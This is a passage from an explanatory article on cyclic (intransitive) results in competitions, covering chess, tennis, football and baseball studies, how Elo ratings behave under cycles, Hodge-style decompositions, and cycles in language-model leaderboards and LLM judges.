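Cycles of three bands were most common, and clusters largest, at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are rated. This held on Lichess in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on the other site in 2019. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the cycles may be one reason so many players get stuck in this range, since they have to learn to answer many different styles before they can improve.

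Much of this has simpler explanations. A three-way cycle through any competitor needs one opponent that it beats and another that it loses to, so the number of cycles can't exceed its wins multiplied by its losses. With 100 opponents, a competitor that beats 50 of them can be in up to 2,500 cycles, one that beats 90 can be in up to 900, and one that beats them all can't be in any. Cycle counts therefore tend to be highest for competitors in the middle of the ranking, even if coin tosses decide all the other results. This also applies to the cycle counts in the DeepMind study, though not to its clusters.

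Filling in missing results with Elo predictions also removes cycles, because Elo predictions can't form one. This probably affected very high and very low ratings most, since few people play at those levels. The researchers didn't check how many cycles chance would produce between neighbouring rating bands, whose true results should be close to even. Okahara and colleagues add that more circular triads don't always mean that results are further from a consistent ranking.

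*JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the largest clusters at middling ratings. Like the other study, it grouped players by Elo rating, so it doesn't show that individual players beat one another in cycles. Neither study does much to test whether ordinary players have more exploitable habits than experts. Researchers would need many games between the same people at each level to test that.

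### Tennis

Professional tennis players often face the same opponents many times. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (Clegg and Cartlidge, 2025) gives a well-known example of a cycle. Rafael Nadal won 24 of his 40 matches against Roger Federer, Federer won 19 of 21 against Nikolay Davydenko, and Davydenko won 6 of 11 against Nadal. Their styles plausibly explain the cycle. Nadal's heavy topspin troubled Federer's one-handed backhand, Davydenko hit the ball early and flat before Nadal's spin could trouble him, and Federer's slices disrupted Davydenko's rhythm.

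Only Federer's record against Davydenko is clearly not luck. Davydenko won six of his 11 matches against Nadal, but one of them had to win at least six. If Nadal and Federer were evenly matched, Nadal would still win 24 or more of their 40 matches about 13 per cent of the time.

The three records also mix different court surfaces. Nadal won 14 of his 16 matches against Federer on clay, but Federer led 11–9 on hard courts, where Davydenko got all six of his wins over Nadal. Federer led both of the others on hard courts, so there was no cycle on that surface. Comparing reef animals at different sites causes the same problem.

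Clegg and Cartlidge also counted cycles across about 40,000 matches between 2012 and 2025, involving 670 men and 640 women. Among triads made up of the two players in a match and an opponent they had in common, 12.4 per cent were circular in the men's game and 13.9 per cent in the women's. But two-thirds of the pairs had met only once. The player favoured by a version of Elo won about 66 per cent of the matches in their test period. If players had a perfect order and the better one always had a 66 per cent chance of winning, single meetings would make 22 per cent of triads circular. Luck would produce fewer than that in practice, because upsets are rarer when players are far apart in skill, but the count alone is not evidence of real cycles.

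A better test is whether two players' past meetings help predict their next one. If real cycles were common, the player who leads the head-to-head record should do better than a rating predicts. Clegg and Cartlidge found that adding the record to Elo didn't improve forecasts for matches in which the record favoured one player and Elo the other.

They also trained a neural network on the full record of who had beaten whom. Combining its forecasts with Elo's was slightly more accurate than using Elo alone, but the improvement also appeared in matches between players with no opponents in common, so the network was probably not learning particular cycles. Combining its forecasts with bookmakers' odds was no more accurate than using the odds alone.

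*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) likewise found that allowing for cycles didn't improve predictions in professional tennis. The Bradley–Terry model predicted 65.8 per cent of test matches correctly, against 65.2 per cent for a more flexible model that allows for cycles. The paper suggests that professionals have to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit any weakness, and that cycles may be more common at lower levels. That suggestion would fit the spinning top, but it hasn't been tested.

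### Football and other team sports

Football clubs change their players and managers, so a lasting cycle between clubs would be surprising. In *Circular Triads of Overperformance in Top European Football Leagues*, van Ours (2026) studied eight seasons in England, Germany, Italy and Spain. In each league, he compared the 11 clubs that were present throughout, each of which played every other 16 times. He found 39 sets of three clubs whose results were "non-transitive", meaning that their margins did not add up as ratings require.

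Eleven clubs form 165 sets of three, so he had 660 sets to test. At the 5 per cent significance level he used, about 33 would qualify by chance. Only three of the 39 were cycles, in which each club took more points from the next than it gave up. In the others, a club typically did better or worse against one opponent than the other results implied, but not by enough to reverse the order.

One of the three cycles is among Inter Milan, Napoli and Juventus. Inter took 8 more points from Napoli than Napoli took from Inter, Napoli led Juventus by 4, and Juventus led Inter by 8. All three leads are smaller than the gap of about 10 points that luck typically produces between two evenly matched clubs over 16 matches.

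Van Ours also estimated how many points each club deserved from the quality of its scoring chances. By this measure, only 2 of the 39 sets were non-transitive, while 25 were non-transitive in the difference between actual and deserved points. He suggests that players may finish their chances better or worse because they expect to win or lose against certain opponents. Luck is a simpler explanation, since selecting the sets with the strangest results mostly selects those with unusually lucky or unlucky finishing.

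Van Ours (2025), in *On Bogey Teams and Circular Triads*, analysed 966 matches among seven Dutch football clubs over 23 seasons and reported eight circular triads. These are cycles in wins relative to bookmakers' expectations, so a club can be part of one by losing less often than expected to a stronger rival. With 35 possible sets of three clubs and a 10 per cent significance level, chance alone would produce perhaps four or five triads. Finding eight is suggestive, but the sets overlap, so one unusual rivalry can create several triads.

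The clubs' actual wins are much more orderly. PSV won more often than it lost against each of the other six clubs. Ajax, Feyenoord and AZ came next, in that order, and each had a winning record against every club below it. The only cycle was among the bottom three, where Utrecht led Heerenveen by nine wins, Heerenveen led Vitesse by six, and Vitesse led Utrecht by three, over 46 matches per pair. If coin tosses decided which club led each pair, seven clubs would produce about nine cycles on average.

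A single season usually contains too few matches to determine whether a sport has cycles. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) applied two statistical methods to the 380 Premier League matches of 2022–23. One removed every cyclic term from the model, while the other kept some and produced results that no ranking could represent. In Formula 1's 2007 season, Kimi Räikkönen finished ahead of Fernando Alonso more often than behind him, Alonso did the same against Lewis Hamilton, and Hamilton did the same against Räikkönen. Van Ours notes that this could easily be luck because there were few races.

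In basketball, Singh and Davidov tested nine NBA seasons, each with 30 teams, and rejected the model that gives each team a single number. This is stronger evidence against simple ratings, but not for cycles, because the model can fail even when all the teams fit into one order. In baseball, a study of nine American League seasons found that allowing for intransitivity improved predictions.

Combat sports may be a better place to look for cycles, since a wrestler and a kickboxer can differ more than two tennis players. Clegg and Cartlidge suggest testing their method on mixed martial arts. But professional fighters rarely meet the same opponent more than a few times, so it would be hard to tell a real cycle from a few surprising results.

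## What happens to Elo and similar ratings when results are cyclic?

Elo ratings still settle to one set of values when results are cyclic, but those values depend on who plays whom. If the schedule changes, the ranking can change even when the players' chances against one another stay the same. Players can therefore raise their ratings by choosing their opponents. Ratings can still be useful because they often predict results better than models that allow for cycles.

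### One cycle, several rankings

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. If every pair meets equally often, each player wins half of their games. The three ratings are then equal, so Elo forecasts 50 per cent for every game. Every forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, but no other ratings fit the results better.

Now suppose that A and B meet nine times as often as the other pairs. Out of every 11 games, nine are between A and B, one is between B and C, and one is between C and A. A rating stops drifting when the player's forecast wins match their real wins. C wins 0.7 games against A and 0.3 against B on average, or 1 in total, and the forecasts for C's two games add up to 1 only if C's rating is exactly halfway between the other two. A wins 6.3 games against B and 0.3 against C, or 6.6 in total. If A's lead over B is d points, then

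9 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) + 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/800)) = 6.6

The solution is about 122 points. If the average rating is 1500, A has 1561, C has 1500 and B has 1439.

| Game | True chance that the first player wins | Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 70% | 67% |
| **B against C** | 70% | 41% |
| **C against A** | 70% | 41% |

The forecast for the most common game is nearly right, but the forecasts for the other two games favour the player who usually loses. C ranks below A, although C usually beats A.

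If B and C meet nine times as often as the other pairs, the order becomes B, A, C. If C and A do, the order becomes C, B, A. Any of the three players can come first.

The errors are largest when one pair never meets. If A and C never play, A's rating is 147 points above B's, and B's is 147 above C's. Elo then gives A an 84 per cent chance of beating C, but the true chance is 30 per cent.

### Why the schedule matters

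Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that at least two schedules lead to different ratings unless the odds multiply along every chain of players, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

Their proof uses schedules without closed loops, where only one chain of games connects any two players. The gap between two players' ratings is then the sum of the gaps along that chain. In the example, a loop-free schedule in which A plays B puts A 147 points above B. If A and B each play only C, A is 294 points below B. Schedules that mix all three pairs can produce any gap in between. Hamilton and colleagues call the set of all ratings possible under different schedules the "Elotope". It is a single point when ratings fit the results perfectly, and it grows as the results become more cyclic.

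For any one schedule, however, they proved that exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero, apart from adding the same number to everyone's rating. The only condition is that a chain of games links every pair of players. Ratings tend to move toward these values.

These ratings also fit the data best, meaning they make the observed results most probable, because the best fit also requires each player's predicted number of wins to equal their actual number. So Elo finds the best single number for each player, but which number is best depends on which games they played.

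Real ratings keep moving around this point because every game changes them. The proof also assumes a fixed schedule. Many tournaments and websites pair players with similar ratings, so the ratings affect the schedule, which then affects the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues cite other work in which ratings failed to settle under this kind of pairing.

### A wrong order without a cycle

Elo can also get the order wrong when there is no cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A beats both B and C about 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C about 88 per cent of the time. A is the Condorcet winner. But if all pairs meet equally often, B wins 64 per cent of its games and A wins 60 per cent, so Elo ranks B first.

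This happens because Elo ranks players by their average win rate when all pairings are equally likely. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves this and also shows that average win rate gives the true order under strong stochastic transitivity. Xing's example breaks that condition, which would require A to beat C at least 88 per cent of the time.

With an uneven schedule, even strong stochastic transitivity is not enough. Suppose that the true order of four players is A, B, C, D, with these chances:

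| Chance that row beats column | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| **B** | – | 55% | 90% |
| **C** | – | – | 60% |

If the only games are A against C, C against D and B against D, A is rated 141 points above D and B is rated 382 points above D. B therefore leads A by 241 points, although A does at least as well as B against every opponent. B leads because B played D, and beats D more often than the other two results imply A would.

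### Choosing opponents

In the first example, A's rating rises from 1500 to 1561 just because A plays B more often. Players who know which styles they struggle against can raise their ratings on purpose by entering events where those opponents are unlikely to appear. Two equally good players may also get different ratings by accident, because one lives near opponents who suit their style.

When Elo's forecasts are right, players gain no points on average by choosing weak opponents, because they lose so many points in the occasional upset. They can gain on average only from games in which Elo underestimates them, and a cycle guarantees that such games exist.

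Wrong forecasts can inflate a rating, as a recent dispute in chess shows, although the cause there was a rule and not a cycle. FIDE used to treat any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, at which the stronger player's expected score is 0.92. With the K of 10 that applies to top players, every win therefore earned 0.8 points, however weak the opponent. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points by winning 11 games against opponents rated no higher than 2250.

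He was not trying to raise his rating, according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025). He needed 40 games to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion. But *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players* (2025) reports that FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said at least five other top players had regularly played strings of very weak opponents. Grandmaster David Howell replied that such "farming" was never a big issue and that the new cut-off was arbitrary.

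Since October 2025, FIDE has used the full rating gap for the roughly 70 players rated 2650 or more. It later removed the rating-based place in the 2028 Candidates Tournament, according to Le360's *World chess body FIDE overhauls World Cup, Candidates qualification*.

FIDE could fix its forecasts because the error was the same for everyone with a large rating gap. No such correction exists for a cycle, because raising A's rating to improve the forecast against B makes the forecast against C worse.

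### Measuring how cyclic a game is

Hamilton and colleagues also propose a statistic that compares how much of a pairwise table fits a ranking with how much runs in loops. It starts from the natural logarithm of the odds for each pair. Each player's average over the whole row, counting zero against themselves, serves as a rating. The differences between these ratings form the transitive part of the table, and whatever remains is the cyclic component. The size of each part is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The statistic is

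I = (1 + size of the cyclic component) / (1 + size of the transitive part)

In the 70 per cent cycle, every entry is 0.847 or −0.847, so each row averages zero and there is no transitive part. The size of the cyclic component is 2.08, so I is about 3.1.

The researchers tested the statistic on three simulated rock-paper-scissors players, with draws counting as half a win. The formula gives these values for some of their cases:

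| How the three players choose | I |
|---|---|
| All choose each gesture equally often | 1 |
| Only rock or scissors, with rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time | 0.31 |
| Each favours a different gesture two-thirds of the time | 2.3 |
| Each favours a different gesture 90% of the time | 5.5 |

Values above 1 mean that the cyclic part is larger than the transitive part. The statistic gives sensible results in these tests, but a value of 1 can mean either that the two parts are equally large or that neither exists. Both parts also tend to grow with the number of players, which makes it hard to compare groups of different sizes.

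Results can also have a cyclic component without containing a cycle. In the second row, the first player beats the second 70 per cent of the time, the second beats the third 70 per cent of the time, and the first beats the third 90 per cent of the time. The players have a perfect order, but ratings based on the first two results would predict that the first player beats the third 84 per cent of the time, so they can't match all three results.

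The main practical obstacle is getting enough data, because the statistic requires a reliable win rate for every pair. In the simulations, the estimate got close to the true value only after more than 1,000 games per pair, though far fewer games gave a rough indication.

### When ratings remain useful

Ratings can predict well even when the model behind them is wrong. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight large sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis and Scrabble, and rejected it for all eight. As with basketball, these rejections aren't evidence of cycles, because with so many games the test can detect even a slight error in the shape of the forecasting curve.

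They then compared Elo with two methods that can represent cycles. One gives each player several numbers, and the other uses each pair's past win rate. The table shows the average forecasting error. Always forecasting 50 per cent would give an error of 0.693.

| | Games per competitor | Elo | Several numbers each | Past win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **StarCraft players** | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
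| **Tennis players** | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| **Language models** | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| **Hearthstone decks** | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Elo did better where competitors had played few games. The tennis data contain 190,230 matches among 7,245 players, who form about 26 million pairs, so more than 99 per cent of pairs never met. A method that estimates each pair separately has almost no data to use, while Elo uses every match a player has played. The other methods did better for the 27 deck types in the card game Hearthstone, where every deck had thousands of results.

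*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* describes another flexible method that did better than Elo's model on StarCraft II. The best version estimated that more than 70 per cent of triples of players violated stochastic transitivity. The paper defines transitivity strictly, so a triple counts as a violation if one player merely does better against the stronger of the other two than against the weaker, even if the three don't form a cycle.

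A rating is still a good summary for forecasting ordinary games when players meet a wide range of opponents. When all players meet equally often, it ranks them by how often they beat the rest of the group, even in a cyclic game. It is much less reliable for predicting which of two particular players would win, especially if they have played different opponents.

### Cycles among language models

The website Chatbot Arena publishes closely watched ratings of language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. People put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site first used Elo, then switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that this method assumes models are paired without bias.

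Elo ratings depend on the order of the games as well as their results, a problem that switching to Bradley–Terry removes. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at triples in which most voters preferred A to B and B to C. The final ranking kept this order in 77 per cent of triples with Bradley–Terry and 68 per cent with Elo. The remaining triples need not be cycles, since a majority based on a few votes can easily be wrong.

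Xing looked for a cyclic component in 15,001 Arena votes, excluding ties, on 74 pairs of models. It made up 4.2 per cent of the total squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent from chance alone. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But after allowing for chance, giving each model a single rating lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one. Xing also warns that combining votes from different people and on different questions can create cyclic patterns.

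Some of the misfit probably has nothing to do with cycles. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that ratings underestimate how often the better of two related models wins. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. For two versions of the same model, the log odds were typically 1.37 times as large as the ratings predicted, which would raise a 70 per cent forecast to 76 per cent.

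The likely reason is that similar models give similar answers, so voters decide on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, and statistical models that allow for cycles predicted new votes almost no better than ordinary ratings did.

A few cycles appear in smaller tables. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined seven sets of human votes on systems that produce text, images or video, and four of the sets had no strict ranking. Among eight image generators, B beat D with 52 per cent of the votes, D beat C with 52 per cent, and C beat B with 51 per cent. With margins this small, the cycle could easily be due to chance. All seven sets had a Condorcet winner, so the cycles never affected first place.

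### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to compare answers, because human votes are slow and expensive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took several sets of three models and had two other models judge each set's answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4 to 8 per cent of instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive for 21 to 23 per cent, only slightly below the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce.

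Much of the intransitivity came from the order in which the judge was given the answers. For more than 96 per cent of instructions, swapping the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences sometimes formed a cycle even when swapping the answers made no difference, so order was not the only cause.

Newer judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

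Fewer cycles don't necessarily mean better judgement, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce any. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), asking judges to write out their reasoning before comparing two answers made them more accurate but also more intransitive. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests caution for another reason, since a model that sometimes answers according to one consistent order and sometimes another can produce a cycle when its answers are combined, as Condorcet's voters do.

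Cycles can also come from combining several measures of performance. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as speed and length of answer as voters, and found at least one cycle among models in 51 of 57 exam subjects. A subject counted if any three models formed a cycle on any three measures, so the result shows that such cycles are easy to find, but not how common they are.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, but the ranking still depended on which models were compared with each other. To save money, evaluators often compare every model with one fixed opponent and rank the models by win rate. The researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, and only 20 per cent of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings.

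In the 70 per cent cycle, this method gives the order C, A, B if the fixed opponent is A; A, B, C if it is B; and B, C, A if it is C. Xu and colleagues had every model face every other and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. After they adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. The improvement is small, but comparing every pair also removes the need to choose a fixed opponent, a choice that could determine the order.

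## How can the cyclic part of a set of results be measured?

Statisticians measure the cyclic part of a set of results by splitting the table of pairwise results into two parts, one made up of rating differences and the other of loops that no ratings can reproduce. The loops are easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because luck also produces them. Models that use the loops to predict results did better than ordinary ratings in studies of baseball and the computer game StarCraft II, but gained little or nothing in tennis and several other datasets.

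### Splitting the table

The split works on any measure of how strongly one item beats another, such as an average margin or the logarithm of the odds. On the log-odds scale, 0 is an even contest, 1 is a 73 per cent chance of winning and 2 is an 88 per cent chance. Suppose A's log-odds of beating B are 2, B's log-odds of beating C are 1, and C and A are evenly matched.

The log-odds are 2 for A beating B, 1 for B beating C and 0 for C beating A. Rating differences always add up to zero around a loop, because each rating is added once and subtracted once. These log-odds add up to 3, so no ratings can fit them. Dividing the 3 equally among the three pairs gives a cyclic part of 1 for each pair, and subtracting that leaves the ratings part, which is 1, 0 and −1.

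| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Results** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Ratings part** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Cyclic part** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the ratings part, A is one point above both B and C, who are level. The cyclic part makes up 3/5 of the total sum of squares. The sums of squares of the two parts always add up to this total, for the same reason that the squares of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square of the longest side.

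With more items, the ratings part is the set of rating differences that fit the results with the smallest total squared error. In a complete table, each item's rating is its row average, as in Hamilton and colleagues' statistic. The cyclic part for A against B is the sum of the totals around every loop from A to B to a third item and back to A, divided by the number of items.

Mathematicians call this split a combinatorial Hodge decomposition. Jiang, Lim and colleagues applied it to rankings in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). They argued that a ranking is incomplete without a "certificate of reliability", which is the size of the part of the results that the ratings fail to reproduce.

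Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings differ slightly from the ratings part of the split. If A, B and C all play one another equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 20 Elo points above C, while the split rates them equally. Okahara and colleagues explain that a model fitted to wins and losses can't cleanly separate the ratings from the loops. Log-odds are infinite when one side has won every game, so researchers have to adjust short records before splitting them.

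### Comparison with counting circular triads

The example is 60 per cent cyclic but has no circular triad, because A and C are level. With three items, a cyclic share above 2/3 guarantees a cycle, and a share of 1/3 or less rules one out. Between those values, there may or may not be a cycle.

Counting circular triads ignores how strong they are. Three players who each beat the next 51 per cent of the time form one circular triad, and so do three who each beat the next 99 per cent of the time. In log-odds, the cyclic part is 0.04 per pair in the first group and 4.6 in the second. The cyclic share is 100 per cent in both, because neither group has any ratings part, so the size of the cyclic part is worth reporting as well as its share.

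If every pair has played only once, the split gives no information beyond the count of circular triads. If each win in the five-player table at the start scores 1 and each loss −1, the cyclic share is 20 per cent plus 16 points for each circular triad. That table has two triads, so its cyclic share is 52 per cent. Even a perfect order has a cyclic share of 20 per cent, because ratings predict that the best player beats the worst by more than the second best does, while here every win counts the same.

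### Missing pairs

A loop can go undetected if two of its members have never met. If C and A had never met in the first example, ratings would fit the other two results perfectly, and the measured cyclic part would be zero.

Missing pairs can also leave a loop that contains no complete triple. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with log-odds of 1, but A has never met C and B has never met D. The four ratings are equal and the observed results are entirely cyclic. If both missing contests were even, the cyclic share of the full table would still be 100 per cent. If both had log-odds of 2, in either direction, the share would be 67 per cent.

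Jiang and colleagues call a loop like this harmonic, and use "curl" for loops that break down into complete triples. They suggest that when most of the inconsistency is curl, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the broad order is sound. For example, food lovers might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. The rule is risky because a complete table has no harmonic part, so all its inconsistency is curl, even if the item at the bottom beats the one at the top.

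Okahara and colleagues avoid the harmonic part by modelling every pair, including pairs that never met. They point out that the results for those pairs are extrapolations from the model.

### Is the cyclic part larger than luck would produce?

Luck makes almost every real table of results partly cyclic. In the three-item example, if each pair plays five games, chance typically shifts the loop total by about 2, so a total of 3 is weak evidence of a real cyclic part. With 20 games per pair, chance typically shifts it by about 1, so a total of 3 is unlikely to be luck. Tests for a cyclic part can show that ratings don't fit the results, but not that there is a cycle. In this example, no number of games would reveal a cycle, because C and A really are level.

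Larger tables give luck more room. Thirty items form 435 pairs but have only 29 independent rating gaps, which leaves 406 independent ways for random variation to look cyclic. Singh and Davidov allow for this in four steps:

1. Find the ratings that best fit the average margins.
2. For each pair, square the difference between the average margin and the rating gap, multiply by the number of contests, and add up the results.
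3. Simulate many tables with the same schedule and the same amount of random variation, but no loops, and calculate the same total for each.
4. Reject the ratings model if the real total is larger than 95 per cent of the simulated ones.

The ratings used in the simulations don't matter, because they cancel out in the second step.

In one set of simulations, Singh and Davidov used 30 items with two overlapping loops among them and ten contests per pair. Their test detected the loops 82 per cent of the time. Counting circular triads detected them 8 per cent of the time, barely above the 5 per cent false-alarm rate that such a test allows.

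Including pairs with little data can make the test less likely to detect a loop. In another simulation, three items formed a loop and each pair of them had met 20 times, while most other pairs had met two or three times. The test detected the loop 11 per cent of the time using every pair, and 69 per cent of the time using only pairs with at least 20 contests. But researchers should choose which pairs to include before seeing the results, because picking those that look cyclic would produce false alarms.

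A raw count of cycles can be misleading when each pair has been compared only a few times. In *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for three-way cycles in two sets of sushi preferences. They found none among ten kinds of sushi, with about 2,200 comparisons per pair. Among 100 kinds, with about five comparisons per pair, they reported cycles in 27 per cent of all possible three-way loops, counting the two directions round each triple separately. The exact figure isn't reliable, because counted that way, coin tosses would give 12.5 per cent and a complete table of 100 items without ties can't exceed 13 per cent. But luck would still produce many cycles with so few comparisons per pair.

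A significant test result doesn't show that the cycles last, either. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* notes that ratings can also fail to fit because competitors improve or decline over time, which isn't a true cycle. Singh and Davidov rejected the ratings model in all nine basketball seasons and listed the teams involved in cycles each season. They measured the overlap between two seasons as the number of teams on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlaps average about 0.3. Picking 12 of the 30 teams at random each season would give about 0.25, so there is little sign that the same teams keep forming cycles.

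### Which loops are responsible?

The cyclic part can be split into loops in more than one way. For example, the loop from B to C to D and back to B is the sum of three loops through A (A-B-C, A-C-D and A-D-B), because the steps to and from A cancel out. Twenty items form 1,140 triples, but only 171 of the loops around those triples are independent.

*Modeling cyclicality* therefore looks for the shortest list of loops that fits the results. In the 2022–23 Premier League season, measured by the quality of each team's scoring chances, it settled on three sets of clubs:

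- Aston Villa, Brighton and West Ham
- Chelsea, Liverpool and Manchester United
- Leeds, Leicester and Manchester City

The paper calculates that someone who knew about these loops could expect to win 19.5 units from nine one-unit bets at odds based on ratings alone. More than half of that would come from one fixture, Leicester against Manchester City. The calculation assumes that the loops are real and exactly as strong as estimated, which is a strong assumption with only two matches per pair and 1,140 triples to choose from. The paper doesn't test the bets on later matches.

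### Models that can predict cycles

If a loop is real, a model that includes it should predict new results better than ratings do. Researchers usually fit the model to some of the results and test it on the rest. The hard part is deciding which loops to keep, because a model that can fit any table of results can also fit loops that arose by chance.

**Clustered corrections.** In *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2023), Spearing, Tawn and colleagues start with ratings and add a correction to the log-odds of each pair. To limit the number of different corrections, they assume that many pairs share the same one. They also let teams of similar strength share a rating, and estimate the number of different corrections and ratings from the data.

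They tested the model on nine American League baseball seasons, from 2010 to 2018, with 14 or 15 teams in each. For each season, they fitted it to a random 70 per cent of games, predicted the other 30 per cent, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows how far each model's average forecasting error fell below 0.693, the error from giving each team a 50 per cent chance of winning every game.

| Model | Average reduction over nine seasons | Best season for the model |
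|---|---|---|
| **Bradley–Terry** | 0.017 | 0.046 |
| **Attack and defence traits** | 0.021 | 0.048 |
| **Majority of several skills** | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| **Clusters of deviations** | 0.047 | 0.073 |

The cluster model did best in every season, and its total gain over coin tossing was 2.8 times that of Bradley–Terry. In 2018, one size of correction was enough. The largest deviation that Spearing and colleagues describe from that season was Baltimore's record against Tampa Bay: Baltimore won 11 of their 19 games despite ranking lower.

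This is the strongest evidence here that allowing for intransitivity can improve predictions, but the test was fairly easy. Splitting the games at random let the model use September games to predict May games. The model could also benefit from temporary effects, such as an injury during a series between the same two teams. Predicting later games from earlier ones would be a stricter test. The model also does not account for home advantage, although in 2010 and 2011 some pairs of teams played up to 70 per cent of their games at one team's ground.

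**Several traits per player.** The "blade-chest" model, which Chen and Joachims published in 2016, gives each player two points on a map, one for attack (the blade) and one for defence (the chest). A player has an advantage if their blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from their own chest. For rock-paper-scissors, we can put rock's blade at scissors' chest, scissors' blade at paper's chest and paper's blade at rock's chest. Another model gives each player several skills and predicts that the player who is better at most of them wins, as in the example of the princess's suitors. Both models did only slightly better than Bradley–Terry, as the baseball table shows.

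Duan and colleagues developed a more general version in which the model also learns how the traits interact. They compared the share of results that each model predicted correctly:

| Data | Bradley–Terry | General trait model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten kinds of sushi** | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| **100 kinds of sushi** | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| **Ratings of jokes** | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| **An election** | 65.3% | 65.4% |
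| **Street Fighter IV characters** | 53.3% | 53.6% |

All these gains are smaller than the reported uncertainty. Duan and colleagues argue that accuracy can fail to reveal cycles, and give an invented example with five players and 96 games. Ratings pick the wrong favourite in two of the eight pairs that met, but those pairs played only three games each, so accuracy falls only from 66.7 to 64.6 per cent. Their point about accuracy is fair, but the example doesn't show that the trait model found cycles in the real datasets.

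**Approximately low-rank tables.** *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* assumes that the table of log-odds is close to a sum of a few simple patterns. Each pattern gives every player two numbers, u and v, and adds this amount to the log-odds of player i against player j:

u_i v_j − v_i u_j

If every v is 1, this is the difference between two ratings, u_i − u_j. If u and v instead place three players evenly around a circle, each player beats the next. The model limits the total size of the patterns, and the researchers chose the limit that gave the best predictions for a separate set of matches.

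In StarCraft II, the model predicted 76.6 per cent of test matches correctly, compared with 71.3 per cent for Bradley–Terry. The data covered 1,958 professional players, and only 1.9 per cent of pairs had met in the matches used to fit the model. In tennis, it did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry.

Some of the large StarCraft gain may not come from cycles. The matches span 2010 to 2016, and both models ignore dates. A player who improved during those years would look stronger against recent opponents than against earlier ones, a pattern that a flexible table can represent but a single rating can't. Tang and colleagues, who also studied StarCraft, found that giving each player several numbers produced slightly worse forecasts than Elo ratings, which change after every game.

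**The Bayesian Hodge model.** Okahara and colleagues model results as the sum of ratings, loops and the effects of known facts about each pair. They assume that most loops are close to zero unless the data strongly suggest otherwise. The model gives a range of plausible values for each part instead of a single estimate.

They applied it to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. The birds formed five mated pairs. Males usually dominated females, with estimated odds of about 6 to 1, but females had a very slight edge over their own mates, which creates cycles. For example, one female, a15, dominated her mate, a55, who dominated another male, a39, who dominated a15. The cyclic part made up 43 per cent of the table, and sex and mating explained about a third of that. With about 240 fights per pair on average, the cycles are unlikely to be due to luck. But the original observer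 noted that dominance between males and females could reverse in the breeding season, so some of the cycles may come from combining results from different months.

The model's results are less certain with less data. For nine guanacos (relatives of the llama) with 503 recorded interactions, the model estimated a 63 per cent probability of a consistent order.

Okahara and colleagues used these data to describe the animals' relationships, not to predict new contests, so the examples don't show a gain in prediction over Bradley–Terry. In simulations with ten items and 20 contests per pair, their model's 95 per cent ranges contained the true log-odds 92 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Bradley–Terry and 67 per cent for the baseball model. They generated the simulated data from their own model, which gave it an advantage.

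### What the extra flexibility costs

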